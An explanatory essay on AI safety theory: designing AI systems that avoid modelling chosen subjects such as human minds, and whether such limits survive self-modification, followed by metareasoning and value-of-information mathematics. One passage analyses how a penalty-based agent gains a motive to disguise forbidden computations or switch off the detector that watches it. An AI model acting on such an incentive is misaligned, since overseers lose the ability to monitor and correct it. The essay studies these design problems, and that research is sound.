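# AI systems that limit their own inquiry, and whether the limits last

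## What does it mean for an AI to limit its own inquiry?

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm, have proposed systems that avoid learning about chosen subjects. Such a system would be good at its work but have no detailed picture of, say, human psychology and no tendency to form one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the idea in a short encyclopedia entry, *Epistemic exclusion* (2015). He asked how one would build an AI that neither knew nor wanted to know what was inside your basement but was really good at predicting everything else in the world.

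The basement stands for any subject a designer might not want an AI to investigate. Closing off a subject is difficult partly because facts about it are connected to other facts. The water bill and the noises under the floor are evidence of what happens in the basement, so an AI that predicts them well may end up with what is effectively a model of the basement.

*Inquiry* means anything an agent does to learn something: running a computation, making an observation or doing an experiment. Computation counts because an agent can learn facts by reasoning as well as by observing. An *epistemic exclusion* is a design feature that makes an AI not model some part of reality, or model it only crudely, and ideally not want to model it. For example, a crude model of a basement might treat it as a box at a steady temperature. Yudkowsky expected most practical uses to tolerate some leakage. An imperfect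 exclusion may still serve its purpose well enough.

*Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky's entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, lists the problem of limiting an AI's inquiry among several about building an AI that carries out limited orders and then stops. Such an AI does not need to be as powerful as possible, so its designers can leave some abilities out.

### Which subjects, and why

Human minds are the subject most often proposed as off limits to an AI. An AI that predicts people in detail could manipulate its operators, and a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer. Both worries appear in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* and in *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant.

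According to Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a far more intelligent being elsewhere in the universe could run many copies of an AI. The AI would then conclude that it is probably one of the copies, and would believe whatever the being wants it to believe about its surroundings. This works only on an AI that thinks about such beings.

Steven Byrnes, in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), wanted to keep an AI from learning about itself. He argued that a system with no notion of its own existence has nothing to protect and no scheme for changing the world through its answers. Limits on dangerous science address a different worry, which is human misuse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text on dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons, from its models' data before training began.

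### Agents and language models

Much of the theory concerns an idealised decision-maker, the *expected-utility agent*. It has a world model, the internal representation with which a system predicts its surroundings, and this supplies a probability for each outcome of each action. It also has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is. The agent weights each number by its probability, adds up, and takes the action *a* with the highest total:

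EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(s), summed over the possible outcomes s.

Suppose an agent that maximizes expected utility manages a house and puts the chance of a flooded basement at one in ten. A plumber costs 100 and prevents all damage, while an unattended flood costs 2,000. Calling the plumber has an expected utility of −100 and doing nothing has 0.1 × −2,000 = −200, so the agent calls. It would do better still to look downstairs first, since nine times in ten it could then save the fee. The agent therefore has an incentive to look even if it wasn't designed to be curious, and a designer who wants it to stay out of the basement has to counteract that incentive.

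The same approach works over many steps, with more to keep track of. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and the agent's action. Once the agent's policy is fixed, every possible history has a probability, and the utility function assigns a score to each whole history.

A *language model* is a large neural network that developers train on a great deal of text until it predicts well what comes next. It writes by predicting a word or part of a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers don't write a utility function for it or designate a component as its world model, though the network learns a great deal about the world by learning to predict what people write about it.

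Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* lets the model work in steps and gives people a record to read, but the record is incomplete because a model can use a fact without writing it down.

The first chatbots only replied to messages. Newer systems also browse the web, write and run code and carry out long projects, which brings them closer to the agent described in the theory. Whether they want anything is a hard question, and *Math for AI safety* borrows a modest answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that talk of goals is useful when it helps to describe and predict behaviour. For example, if an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In this sense, a system does not want to know what is in the basement if it passes up easy chances to find out and would keep doing so in new circumstances.

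### Keeping the limit

What a system wants matters most when it can alter itself or build other systems. A property is *reflectively stable* if an agent able to change itself would choose to keep it. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives the example of an agent that cares only about paperclips, which will build only successors that care about paperclips. Its goal is reflectively stable, but a terrible property can be as stable as a good one.

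A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility clears some threshold. It will approve of building another satisficer. It may also approve of building a maximiser, which always chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, because it expects the maximiser's results to clear the threshold too. Satisficing can therefore disappear the first time the agent rewrites itself, even though the rewrite meets the agent's own standard.

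A lock on the basement door would keep the house-managing agent out. But if the agent's utility function still counts only money, it has no reason to lock its successor out too, and it has a reason not to, which is to avoid the plumber's fee.

### Five people and a football score

"Leaving a subject alone" covers several conditions that are easy to confuse. For example, a football match ended 2–1 last night, and five people in an office do not mention the score this morning.

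Someone who watched a match but keeps quiet about it is *not saying*. They have the knowledge but don't report it. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a poison does the same if the chemistry is still in its network. Keeping quiet is also harder than it sounds. In one run of the experiments in *Trilemma* (2026), an AI agent acting for a user called Alice had to pass over a task without disclosing that a colleague was the reason. Any other excuse would have been false. Once the organiser named "a colleague" as an acceptable obstacle, even a pointed refusal to explain would have revealed the reason. The agent posted nothing and passed up the task.

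Another person was on a plane all evening and simply does *not know* the score. Removing text before training aims to put a model in the same condition. This condition does nothing to prevent later learning, since the traveller will know the score as soon as someone mentions it.

*Not thinking about* something means having the facts needed to reach a conclusion but not working it out. Suppose someone missed a match but saw the league table before and after it. The home side's goals scored went from 31 to 33, and its goals conceded went from 20 to 21. Subtraction would show that the home side won 2–1, but this person has never done the subtraction.

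A football fan who has recorded a match to watch tonight does *not want to find out* the score. The fan leaves the radio off, asks friends not to mention the match, and walks out of the kitchen when the talk turns to football. This takes some knowledge, because the fan has to recognise a spoiler in time to avoid it. According to Arbital, an AI that avoids modelling human minds has the same requirement, since it needs a reliable way to tell every time it is starting to model one.

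The fifth person also has the two league tables and began the sum, but lost track of the columns and gave up because nothing depended on the answer. This is *stopping because more thought is not worth the effort*. Metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop and act, defines this precisely. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in a decision from running it, minus the loss from the time and resources it uses. If offered a bet on the score, this person would finish the sum.

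Suppose somebody now writes "2–1" on the office whiteboard. The traveller and the two people with league tables learn the score and do not mind. Only the fan looks away. Similarly, an AI limited only by ignorance loses that limit when it learns the missing fact, and an AI that has merely stopped thinking about a subject will start again when computation takes fewer resources or the stakes rise. This is why the last part of the definition of an epistemic exclusion says that the AI does not want to model the subject. Without that condition, the limit lasts only while circumstances stay the same.

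An AI's behaviour on a single occasion often isn't enough to tell which condition holds. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) gave language-model agents an extra command that would return the complete, correct solution to their task. Some agents came across the command and never called it. To find out why, a judge sorted the agents' reasoning into categories: the agent didn't mention the command, mentioned it without looking further, rejected it as a likely trap, preferred its own approach, or planned to use it but never did. From the agent's behaviour alone, each of these looks like a lack of interest in the answer, though none has to involve a preference for not knowing it.

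### What anyone has tried since 2015

In 2015, Yudkowsky wrote that "nobody has investigated how to do this" in any reflectively stable way. Most of the work since then has been on an easier problem.

*Censoring out-of-domain representations*, from a later MIRI workshop, proposes attaching a second neural network to an AI system's main network. The second network tries to extract forbidden information from the main network's internal state, and the main network is trained to make the extraction fail. Training removes this information only down to the level found in some simple model that the designers already know to be safe. One suggested test was whether the system could play text adventure games well while understanding people no better than a basic language model does. Readers objected that the second network needs a specific definition of what is forbidden. Participants in the discussion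 also conceded that the method is not robust to extremely capable systems, because it reduces the incentive to learn about matters outside the domain but doesn't remove it.

In 2019 *Thoughts on Human Models* still described safe AI without models of people as a neglected area, especially in engineering. Byrnes labelled the self-unaware oracle "preliminary brainstorming", and a commenter replied that nobody had any idea how to build one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a question-answering system with a similar aim. It would have no persistent goals or situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is, how it was trained and what circumstances it is in. The paper acknowledges that such a system might acquire the properties of an agent despite its design. Yudkowsky also returned to the subject in a list of design principles, which he wrote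 as part of a work of fiction and a reader reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. The list includes "Domaining", which has the AI learn only what its task requires, and "Behaviorism", which forbids it from modelling other minds accurately, but it doesn't give a mechanism for achieving its aims.

The nearest thing to a worked design for not wanting to find out is the "oblivious agent" of Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*. Its utility is

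u = u′(s) − k,

where u′ is a hidden scoring function and k measures how much the agent knows about u′. The agent can submit a possible state to u′ and get a score back, but it cannot inspect or modify the function. Once it has chosen an action it forgets the score, so that acting teaches it nothing about u′. It cannot delete anything else from memory. Working out the hidden goal would therefore lower its utility for good, and a rational agent declines to do it.

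This design makes the reluctance part of the agent's own reasoning, which an external barrier does not. But Garcia takes k as given, and a builder would need a way to measure how much a system knows about one particular thing. Garcia also stipulates the ban on modifying u′, which leaves open what the agent would do if it could lift the ban. No one has tested the design, and Garcia thought that experiments were probably not yet possible because agents did not understand other minds well enough.

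Engineers have made much more progress at limiting what AI systems know than at getting them to refuse knowledge. The filtered models of *Deep Ignorance* kept their general abilities and withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to put the missing knowledge in. In its review of such work, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a related technique that steers dangerous knowledge into a small set of the network's parameters during training, so that developers can remove them afterwards. They can then give the full model to trusted users and the reduced one to everyone else. Neither method makes a system refuse the knowledge it lacks, so Yudkowsky's remark about reflective stability still looks broadly right.

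Two questions remain. Can anyone build a generally capable AI system that doesn't think about one particular subject? And would that limit last as the system got better at inferring what it had not been told and at changing itself? The answers could differ, since a limit may hold in a weak system only because the system is weak. Opinion has been split from the start on whether to try to limit AI systems' thinking about distant superintelligences. Arbital's entry advises designers to try to get most kinds of AI not to think about them at all. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied beneath the entry that if humans can imagine such scenarios, it seems "pretty futile" to try to stop sophisticated AI systems from considering them.

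## When does a rational agent stop thinking?

Thinking takes time and energy, so an agent that maximizes expected utility needs a rule for when to stop thinking and act. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) describes a chess player in a tournament who is fairly sure of a pawn move. The player can make the move now, or use more clock time to check it further, study a bishop move that looks nearly as good, or search the board for something new.

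Choosing well what to think about can make up for having much less computing power. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue had to evaluate 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov played at almost the same level by evaluating three a second.

### From chess programs to intensive care

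*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) credits the statistician I. J. Good with the basic idea. In 1952 Good distinguished type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the time and effort reasoning takes, from type II rationality, which takes them into account. In 1968 he proposed using type II rationality to control a chess program's search. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar proposal that J. E. Matheson made independently, also in 1968. Matheson took information value theory, which calculates how much a decision-maker should pay to learn a fact, and applied the same method to computations.

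Eric Horvitz developed the idea for medical software, where slow advice can do harm. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), he split the value of running a program into an object-related part, which is how good the best available action is, and an inference-related part, which reflects the drawbacks of the reasoning itself. These drawbacks include the time it takes and, in one of his examples, a physician's inability to understand the reasons for the machine's recommendation.

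Horvitz and his co-authors applied this to a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program has to advise whether to put her on a ventilator. Untreated respiratory failure could lead to cardiac arrest, but unnecessary ventilation may mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. Ventilation is the better choice once the probability of respiratory failure passes a threshold. The program calculates upper and lower bounds on that probability from a network of 37 medical variables, and narrows them as it runs. In a typical case, the gap between the bounds halved every 36 seconds. Once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, more precision cannot change the advice. They found that the estimate could cross the threshold well before the program reached its final answer.

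Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, calculated the best moment to stop. In one of their models, the quality of a decision after t seconds of thought is 1 − e^(−kt). This rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, and k sets how fast it rises. Each second of delay costs c. The agent should stop when a further instant of thought adds exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

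t* = ln(k / c) / k.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the agent thinks for 9.16 seconds. Doubling c, the penalty for delay, to 0.08 cuts this to 2.23 seconds. At c = 0.1, the formula gives zero, so the agent acts at once.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to each computation an agent might run, most fully in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999) summarises the principle that a computation isn't worth running if its benefit doesn't justify the time and other resources it uses, or if it can't change what the agent does.

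### The value of a computation

For a computation C, the simplest version of the formula is

VOC(C) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(C).

Here b is the agent's current beliefs, and U(b) is the expected utility of its best available act given those beliefs. Running C would change the beliefs to b′. The agent doesn't know the result in advance, so E[U(b′)] averages U(b′) over the possible results, weighted by probability. The last term is the utility lost by running C. The agent runs the computation with the highest value, updates its beliefs and repeats. It stops and acts when no computation has a positive value.

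Suppose a safe act is worth 10, and a risky act is worth 20 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The risky act has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 = 8, so an agent that acts now takes the safe one and gets 10. Suppose the agent can instead first run a computation that shows whether the risky act would succeed. With probability 0.4 it would, and the agent takes it and gets 20; otherwise the agent takes the safe act and gets 10. The expected utility is then 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14. This is 4 more than the agent gets by acting now, so it should run the computation only if running it lowers utility by less than 4.

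If the safe act were worth 20, the same computation would gain nothing, because the agent would take the safe act whatever the result.

Deliberation usually takes many computations, and the result of one affects which to run next. Hay and colleagues treat this process as a decision problem of its own, the *metalevel decision problem*. Its states are the agent's beliefs, rather than situations in the world, and its actions are computations, plus one action that ends deliberation. Each computation reduces the agent's utility by a fixed amount c and moves the agent to a new belief. Ending deliberation yields the expected utility of the best act under the agent's current belief.

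Callaway and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. The manager's state consists of the estimated probability of serious damage in each city. Each computation simulates the storm's effect on one city, and the special action is to stop simulating and give the orders.

This set-up puts a ceiling on how much a rational agent thinks. Let N be the number of computations it runs. An optimal reasoner could always have acted at once, so thinking must leave it at least as well off on average:

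E[value of the act finally chosen] − c × E[N] ≥ value of acting now.

No amount of thinking beats knowing exactly what every act is worth, so

E[value of the act finally chosen] ≤ value of acting with perfect information.

Combining the two inequalities gives

E[N] ≤ (value of acting with perfect information − value of acting now) / c.

The difference in brackets is the *value of perfect information*, which in the example is 14 − 10 = 4. If the agent had only small, inconclusive computations, each with a cost of 0.5, it would run at most eight of them on average. If faster hardware reduced the cost to 0.005, that limit would rise to 800. The bound therefore gives a designer little help in keeping an agent from thinking about a particular subject, because it limits the total amount of thinking, whatever the subject, and loosens as that cost falls.

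The ceiling also applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues give a case in which an act succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, and the alternative succeeds half the time. The agent simulates the uncertain act and counts successes and failures. Whenever the counts are equal, the agent is back where it started, so if the first simulation was worth running, another one is too. The counts can keep returning to equality for any length of time, although long runs are exponentially unlikely and the agent eventually stops with probability one. A rational agent will therefore occasionally think about a decision for longer than the decision was worth, without having made a mistake at any step.

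### Why agents have to approximate

The simple formula values a computation only for its immediate effect, so it fails when two computations are useful only together. Suppose the risky act pays 20 if two long sums come out both odd or both even, and the agent gives that a probability of 0.4. It has no idea whether either sum is odd or even. Working out just one of them, whichever it is, costs 1 and leaves the probability at 0.4, so each computation has a value of −1. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore stops and takes the safe 10. Working out both sums would cost 2, but the agent would then know whether the risky act pays, and it would end up with 12 on average.

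Callaway and colleagues see the same problem in the tornado case. One simulation may not give enough confidence to call off an evacuation, even if two or more would. Their full definition of the value of a computation avoids this problem by assuming that the agent continues optimally afterwards, but this value is much harder to calculate.

An agent that follows the one-step rule may stop too soon, but it never continues too long. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the rule favours another computation, the optimal policy continues too. They propose a "blinkered" policy, under which the agent considers any number of computations in advance, as long as they all concern the same act. This would solve the problem of the two sums.

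One-step estimates can also work well despite the error. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the assumption behind these estimates is untenable in general, but their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. Hay and colleagues later modified a strong Go program to choose its simulations by their estimated value. With 10,000 simulations a move on a small board, the modified version won 64% of its games against the original.

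Exact metareasoning is also computationally hard. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) gives the example of a newspaper company with limited time to compute better delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing time, the most it can save is 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, which saves 4 units. Because one extra hour changes the whole plan, the company can't build up a good plan one hour at a time.

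Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing up time in this way is NP-complete, even when the company can predict perfectly what each hour will achieve. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly. Choosing which of several options to investigate first is NP-hard, even if each option allows only one simple test. Choosing observations to find out what state the world is in can be harder still. Dividing up time becomes easy if each extra hour on a problem brings less improvement than the hour before. But algorithms often fail this condition because they have a set-up phase that brings no improvement.

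One practical response is to learn a stopping rule from experience. The gain from thinking lies between the gain from one computation and the value of perfect information, so Callaway and colleagues wrote a program that estimates it as a weighted mixture of such quantities, minus a penalty for computing. The program adjusts the weights by trial and error. On a problem of when to stop gathering evidence, it came within 5.19% of the best possible performance at every penalty they tried. Where more than one observation was worth making, it outperformed the one-step rule by 6.78% to 35.8%. Language models can likewise learn in training how long to reason before they answer.

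The last difficulty is a regress, because deciding what to think about is itself thinking and takes time. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues discuss a Mars rover that has to plan while a sandstorm approaches. They proved that optimal metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself, but that is still appreciably harder, so the rover would do better to skip the metareasoning and solve the original problem. It could instead decide how much metareasoning to do, but that decision also takes time, and so on without end. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the same point by giving the metalevel a penalty of its own, and concludes that metareasoning falls short as a model of how limited agents decide.

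In practice, designers end the regress with a top-level rule that takes little computation and that the agent follows without further deliberation. Horvitz and Breese's stopping formula needs only a few numbers, so they allowed a constant 0.01 seconds for it and added that to the total. Lin and colleagues have the agent make a one-step estimate at every step, so it gets further chances to think if it underrates thinking at first. Horvitz and colleagues suggested working out the control rules in advance, while the machine is idle.

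Sezener argues that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, while a modest amount can beat both. He compares it to ways of training a neural network. Making random changes to the network takes almost no computation but achieves little, while Newton's method finds very good changes but needs a lot of computation. The usual method takes many steps in roughly the right direction, and often performs best.

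So every practical reasoner follows some rule without working out each time whether the rule helps. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to close off a subject, because an agent can be highly rational and still have questions it doesn't reopen. But a ban on a useful subject differs from a stopping rule in that it makes some decisions worse. A stopping rule makes the agent's decisions better on the whole, so an agent that checked the rule would have reason to approve of it.

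### Stopping by subject

A designer who wants an agent to leave a subject alone needs it to stop even when more thought would improve its decision. Suppose the risky act in the example is an offer that pays 20 if a particular customer accepts it. The agent could determine whether the customer will accept by running a detailed simulation of the customer's mind, but the designer has put human minds off limits. The designer could penalize such computations, remove them from the menu of computations the agent can run, or make the agent prefer not to run them.

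Suppose part of the system detects forbidden computations and subtracts **a penalty** of 5 from the agent's score for each one. Ignoring the computation it uses, simulating the customer is now worth 4 − 5 = −1. The penalty works so far, because the agent takes the safe act without simulating.

The agent might move from running a shop to running a chain of them, so that all the payoffs grow tenfold while the fee stays at 5. The safe act is then worth 100, and the risky one is worth 200 with probability 0.4. Acting now gives 100, and acting after the simulation gives 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140 on average. The simulation improves the decision by 40 and costs 5, so the agent runs it. Any increase in the payoffs of more than a quarter is enough, because the gain then exceeds 5.

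The fee can fail to deter simulation even at the original stakes. If the agent will face two such decisions about the same customer, one simulation serves both and gains 8. Hay and colleagues note a related effect in Go programs. These programs often reuse simulations from earlier moves, so a simulation's value depends on future choices as well as the present one. Under any finite fee, the agent will still run a simulation whenever the answer is worth more to it than the fee.

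The obvious remedy is to set the fee higher than anything the agent could gain. This is possible in principle if the possible gain has a limit. Hay and colleagues assume for simplicity that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. No answer can then be worth more than 1, so any larger fee would deter the agent.

A fee large enough for the most important decisions makes the agent too cautious in small ones, because an agent that plans ahead also counts the fees it might incur by accident. Suppose the most that can ever be at stake is a million, and the designer sets the fee at 1.1 million to be safe. The agent is considering an errand worth 100, such as collecting a parcel. It estimates a one in 10,000 chance that a conversation on the way will set off a forbidden line of thought. The expected fee is 110, which is more than the errand is worth, so the agent stays at home.

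If the penalty for a forbidden thought is infinite, any chance of having one, however small, is an infinite expected loss. The agent would let a factory burn down to avoid a one in a trillion chance of guessing what a firefighter was thinking. Doing nothing probably carries some chance of a forbidden thought too, in which case every option has an expected utility of minus infinity and the agent has no way to choose between them.

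The designer could try to repair this by having the agent minimize the chance of a forbidden thought first and consult the payoffs only to break ties. But exact ties would be rare, so the agent would use all its resources to lower the chance from one in a trillion to one in two trillion.

The metalevel decision problem specifies which computations the agent may run in each state, so a designer can leave the forbidden ones out. In the example, the agent then takes the safe act at the original stakes, at ten times the stakes and at a million times the stakes, because it can't run a forbidden computation by accepting a penalty.

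Removing a computation from the agent's menu has another advantage over charging a fee for it. To decide whether the computation is worth the fee, the agent has to estimate its benefit, which requires some idea of what it might show. The agent therefore has to think about the subject a little to decide whether to think about it more. With the shorter menu, it doesn't need to make the estimate.

Restricting the menu, however, doesn't make the answer less useful. At ten times the original stakes, knowing whether the customer will accept is still worth 40, so the agent will spend up to 40 on any permitted way of finding out. Suppose two permitted computations, one on the customer's past purchases and one on the timing of their replies, cost 3 each and together settle the question. At the original stakes they cost 6 and gain 4, so an agent that plans ahead runs neither. At ten times the stakes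 they gain 40, so it runs both. It chooses them because they are the best computations left on its menu, not to get round the rule.

The agent could also pay a consultant to simulate the customer. Hiring somebody is an act in the world, so a menu that covers only the agent's own computations doesn't exclude it. A designer would have to recognise every such route in advance to block them all.

The designer could instead make the objection a preference, by writing it into the agent's utility function so that any history in which the agent runs a forbidden computation scores lower. For a single decision, this works out the same as a fee. An agent with a dislike worth 5 will still run the computation for a gain of 40, and an unlimited dislike leads to the same paralysis as an unlimited fee.

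The preference changes the agent's attitude to the detector. An agent that only wants to avoid fees gains from any forbidden computation the detector misses, so it has a reason to disguise such computations or switch the detector off. An agent with the preference has a reason to keep the detector accurate, because a forbidden computation leaves it worse off even if it goes undetected. This second agent is closer to an AI that does not want to model the subject.

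The designer still has to decide what the agent should object to. If it objects only to running the forbidden computations itself, it can still hire the consultant. If it objects to anyone running them, it has a reason to interfere with other people. For example, an agent that wanted nobody to model human minds in detail would have a motive to obstruct psychologists. If it objects to having the answer, whatever the source, it would not hire the consultant and would have no reason to obstruct psychologists who kept their results to themselves. But it would then have to avoid evidence as well as computations.

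A combination might work better than any of these alone. The designer could remove forbidden computations from the agent's options and also reject any plan with more than a one in a million chance of leading to one by accident. No payoff would justify an exception, and the agent could ignore risks below the limit and carry on with its work. This looks like the most workable version, although small risks add up. An agent that carried out a million plans, each exactly at the limit, would have about a 63% chance of performing at least one forbidden computation. Applying the limit to the agent's whole working life would prevent that, but an agent that had used up its allowance would then be as timid as one with an unlimited fee. The agent would also still value the customer's answer at 40, so it would keep using whatever permitted evidence it could find.

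## Can a rational agent have no reason to know, or a reason not to know?

The agent that ran the shop kept looking for permitted ways to predict its customer because the answer was worth 40 to it. A limit on its inquiry would be much easier to keep if the answer were worth nothing, or if the agent did better not knowing it. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning a fact before deciding. A well-known theorem restricts when this value can be negative.

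### Free information does not hurt on average

Learning the answer to a question before choosing an act never lowers an agent's expected utility, provided that finding the answer uses up nothing the agent values. I. J. Good, who had proposed type II rationality, published this theorem in 1967, but he was not the first to find it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

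Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof in a few lines. Write P(E) for the probability of an answer E, and EU(A | E) for the expected utility of an act A given that answer. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act to cover every possible answer:

EU(choose now) = max over A of [ Σ P(E) × EU(A | E) ].

An agent that learns first can pick a different act for each answer:

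EU(learn first) = Σ P(E) × [ max over A of EU(A | E) ].

The informed agent could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done without it, so the second quantity is at least as large as the first. It is strictly larger if the agent might get an answer that makes another choice better than its original one.

The theorem is about averages, and learning a fact can still do harm in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so this person stays in. If they learn that it isn't raining, they go out, since that now averages 10. But if it is windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got without knowing. Asking whether it is raining is still a good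 idea, because it is worth 9.33 on average, against 8 for not asking. There is a two-thirds chance that the answer is no, in which case they go out and get 10 on average, and a one-third chance that it is yes, in which case they stay in and get 8.

The proof has four main conditions. The agent must give up nothing to learn, including whatever else it could have done with the time. It must have coherent beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, so that its present probabilities equal the ones it expects, on average, to hold afterwards. It must maximize expected utility both now and later. Finally, learning may change only what the agent believes. Nobody may react to the fact that it looked, and knowing must not alter what the outcomes are worth.

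Pettigrew also stresses that the possible answers must be true and must not overlap. His example is a handkerchief that is rose, teal or ochre with equal probability. Its owner says "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. A listener who takes the owner's words at face value will give teal a probability of one half after either answer and accept the bet, which loses a third of a unit on average. This listener would have done better not to ask. But the listener has misinterpreted the answer, because anyone who understood how the owner chose his words would know that "teal or ochre" always means ochre.

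Computation is harder to fit into the theorem. A perfectly coherent agent gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so only an agent that falls short of full coherence can gain from calculating. The proof still works if the agent treats a computation like an experiment, with a probability for each possible output, and if its present estimates equal the average of the estimates it expects to have after seeing the output. The value of computation in metareasoning relies on the same averaging.

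An agent with skewed estimates has no such guarantee. Suppose it can take a safe act worth 10 or a risky one that it values at 8, and it has a simulator that makes every risky act look worth 12. If it runs the simulator and believes the output, it takes the risky act and loses 2 by its current estimate. Overreaction is dangerous because the agent abandons a good act on weak grounds. Underreaction is a milder fault. The agent changes its mind too seldom, and only when the evidence is more than strong enough, so on average it still does no worse than it would without the output.

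An agent that knew its reasoning about people was skewed would have a reason not to reason about them. It would also have a reason to correct the skew, and once it did, it would no longer have the first reason. If a system limits its inquiry because it reasons poorly, the limit is unlikely to last as its reasoning improves.

### Facts worth nothing

Learning a fact is worth nothing to an agent if no answer would change what it does. This can happen just because of the particular payoffs, but it is more robust when it follows from how facts are connected. One fact *screens off* another when an agent that knows the first can learn nothing more from the second about what it cares about. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a fitness program that recommends how many calories to eat. The right recommendation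 depends on how active the user is, but the program sees only a step count. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone is useless to the program, because it contains no information about the user's activity that the step count lacks.

A *causal influence diagram* helps find such cases. It has a node for each relevant fact, one for the agent's decision and one or more for its utility. An arrow from one node to another means the first influences the second, and the arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before it chooses.

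Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a criterion for diagrams with a single decision. Learning a fact that the decision does not influence can be valuable if and only if, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, an open path connects that fact to some part of the utility that the decision does influence. A path may follow arrows in either direction. Observing B closes a path that runs through a chain (A → B → C) or a common cause (A ← B → C). A path through a common effect (A → B ← C) is closed unless the agent observes B or something that B influences. For example, a flat battery and an empty fuel tank are unrelated, but once a driver knows that the car won't start, ruling out one makes the other more likely.

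An open path means only that the fact would be valuable for some probabilities and payoffs. If every path is closed, the fact has no value under any probabilities and payoffs, so a designer can establish that an AI has no use for it without knowing the exact probabilities.

This holds for the basement. Suppose there is a freezer down there with probability one half, and that it would raise the house's electricity use from 10 units to 12. An AI forecasts the use and loses the square of its error. Without more information, its best forecast is 11, which is off by 1 either way, so it loses 1. If it knew whether there was a freezer, it would forecast 10 or 12 correctly and lose nothing, so knowing is worth 1.

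If the AI has a meter that shows the exact rate of use, it forecasts the meter's reading and loses nothing, so knowing about the freezer is worth 0. In the diagram, the path from the freezer to the AI's loss runs through the rate of use, and observing the rate blocks that path.

The forecast still depends on the freezer, since it is 12 if there is one and 10 if there isn't. Everitt and colleagues say that a fact has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy makes the decision depend on it. To test for one, they first delete the arrows that lead into the decision from observations of no value. A response incentive is possible if the remaining arrows still lead from the fact to the decision. Here the path is freezer → rate → forecast. The AI has no reason to find out about the freezer, yet the freezer affects every forecast it makes. In this simple house the AI could also infer at any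 time whether there is a freezer, because a reading of 12 can only mean that there is one.

Everitt and colleagues found the same pattern in a program that predicts university grades from each applicant's high school. In their example, race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grade. Race has no value of information for the program, because it affects the grade only through the school, which the program already has as an input. The predictions still depend on race, though. If the university hides the school from the program, this dependence goes away, but race would then improve the predictions, and the program would use it if it got access.

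The owner of the house faces a similar choice. With the meter, the AI has no reason to look in the basement, but its forecasts depend on what is there. Without it, the forecasts don't depend on the basement, but the AI would gain 1 by looking.

Screening off also fails if the meter is sometimes wrong. If the meter is right nine times in ten and otherwise shows the other figure, the AI's best forecast after a reading of 12 is 11.8. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36, so knowing about the freezer is worth 0.36.

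A new task can have the same effect, even with a perfect meter. Suppose a heater upstairs also adds 2 units and is on half the time. A reading of 12 could then come from either appliance. The AI doesn't need to know which one to forecast the present rate, but it does if the owner asks for a forecast for tomorrow, when the heater will be off. After a reading of 12, the AI again forecasts 11 and loses 1. It gets that reading half the time, so knowing about the freezer is worth 0.5.

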